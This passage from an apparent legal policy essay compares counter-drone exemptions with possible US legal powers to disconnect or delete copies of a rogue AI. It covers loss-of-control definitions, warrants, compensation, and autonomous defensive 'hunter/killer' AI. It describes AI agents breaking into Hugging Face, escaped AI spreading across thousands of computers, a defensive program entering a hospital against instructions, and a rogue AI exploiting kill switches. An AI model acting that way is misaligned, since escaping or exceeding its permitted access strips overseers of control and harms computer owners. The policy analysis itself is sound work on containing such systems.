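**Targets that do not fit the definition.** The law defines "unmanned aircraft", and a party balloon probably isn't one, but researchers have not agreed on what counts as losing control of an AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, found that even the two definitions with the broadest consensus differ on which outcomes they cover and when to expect them.

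Stix and colleagues quote a definition of loss of control from a group of experts in Singapore that requires "no clear path to regaining control". They also quote a Senate bill whose definition includes an AI that merely operates beyond its intended scope. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would fit the Senate bill's definition but probably not the Singapore one, since the companies contained them within days. Stix and colleagues warn that officials without a workable definition may raise false alarms or miss early signs of a real danger.

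**Expiry dates.** A budget dispute ended the federal drone exemption in 2025. If one ended an AI exemption in the middle of an operation, the remaining copies of the AI could spread again. An expiry date makes Congress review a power, so Congress could keep the date but let officials finish operations already begun.

Local police must wait for FBI training before they can use counter-drone equipment, and they must choose that equipment from federal lists. A similar list of tools for deleting rogue AI would go out of date faster, because a tool that deletes one version of an AI may fail on the next. Congress could require agencies to certify teams and testing methods rather than individual tools. The teams would still have to test each deletion command, as the FBI did before it removed the PlugX spyware.

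An American exemption cannot make an act legal abroad, so the 1994 exemption for drug flights is a better model than the drone laws for action on foreign territory. It protected Americans who helped foreign forces act in their own airspace. An AI version could protect Americans who gave foreign police the means to delete copies of a rogue AI on local servers. But Americans helping Peruvian forces could not stop a shootdown they had doubts about, and the United States might have just as little control over how another country used the tools it was given.

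**State law and damage claims.** States have their own computer-crime laws, so an exemption should expressly override them, as the counter-drone exemption for local police does. Damage claims could be a larger problem than with drones, because a faulty deletion command could wipe files on thousands of computers, while a falling drone might hit one car. The exclusion of claims over discretionary decisions could leave the computers' owners without compensation.

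Section 606 provides compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but not when it closes one. The *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a bill summarized by Rep. Eshoo's office, would require payments to both providers and their customers after a shutdown. Offering similar compensation for operations against rogue AI might encourage owners to report infected computers.

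### One drone and many copies

The comparison with drones fails most clearly on the number of targets. A drone is in one place, and the threat usually ends when it comes down. According to Vox, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so even an AI under control has no single location. A rogue AI might be on thousands of computers with different owners. Officials would therefore need permission for an operation lasting months, whereas the drone exemptions were designed for actions that may take minutes.

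An officer who mistakes a crewed plane for a drone and shoots it down may kill everyone aboard. Officials who delete the wrong software can often restore it from a backup, though deleting software that runs a hospital could still cause serious harm. Disconnecting a suspected copy of a rogue AI is easier to undo than deleting it, so Congress could let officials disconnect copies on weaker evidence than it requires for deletion.

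These differences suggest that AI countermeasures need a smaller legal change than the drone exemptions. The best reason to let an officer act without a judge is lack of time. Time may be short in the first hours after an AI escapes, but not in the weeks of removal that follow. Brief emergency permission to disconnect copies of the AI without a warrant, followed by warrants that judges could issue even if no person had committed a crime, would cover most cases inside the United States.

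### Defensive AI that acts without approval

A rogue AI might act too quickly for people to approve each response. Some participants in RAND's exercise wanted plans for rapidly developing AI for cyberdefence, and Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would search for its opponent. If Congress exempted officers, employees and contractors, it is unclear whether the exemption would cover a defensive AI that chose which computers to enter.

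The people who launch the AI need an exemption, but the AI probably does not, since no court has held that the CFAA's offences apply to an AI. A simple automatic tool should cause little difficulty. FBI agents presumably did not approve each PlugX deletion, but they knew what the command would do. An officer who released a similar program against a clearly described target could reasonably claim the deletions as her own acts.

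That claim weakens as the program makes more of the decisions. The July 2026 drone rule requires an officer to judge the particular drone a threat and send the command. If Congress used the same terms for AI, they would not cover a program that entered a thousand servers on its own assessment, because no officer would have assessed any of them. The Defense Department's exemption is more flexible, since the Secretary defines the threat, but it still authorizes people. Even if the company that built the program were hired as a contractor, the program would still have chosen the servers.

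Suppose the defensive program then entered a hospital's computers against its instructions, becoming a rogue AI itself. The officer might not be exempt, because the entry would be outside her permission. But she might not be guilty either, because the CFAA offence requires intentional access and she did not intend it. The hospital could sue for damages but might not win.

Congress could resolve much of this by exempting the launch of an approved program. A named official would approve its targets, the networks it could enter and a time limit, and would have to be able to stop it. But these legal conditions could make the program easier to defeat. Vermeer warned that a rogue AI might exploit a kill switch built into digital vermin, and that guardrails might leave a hunter/killer AI too weak to compete.
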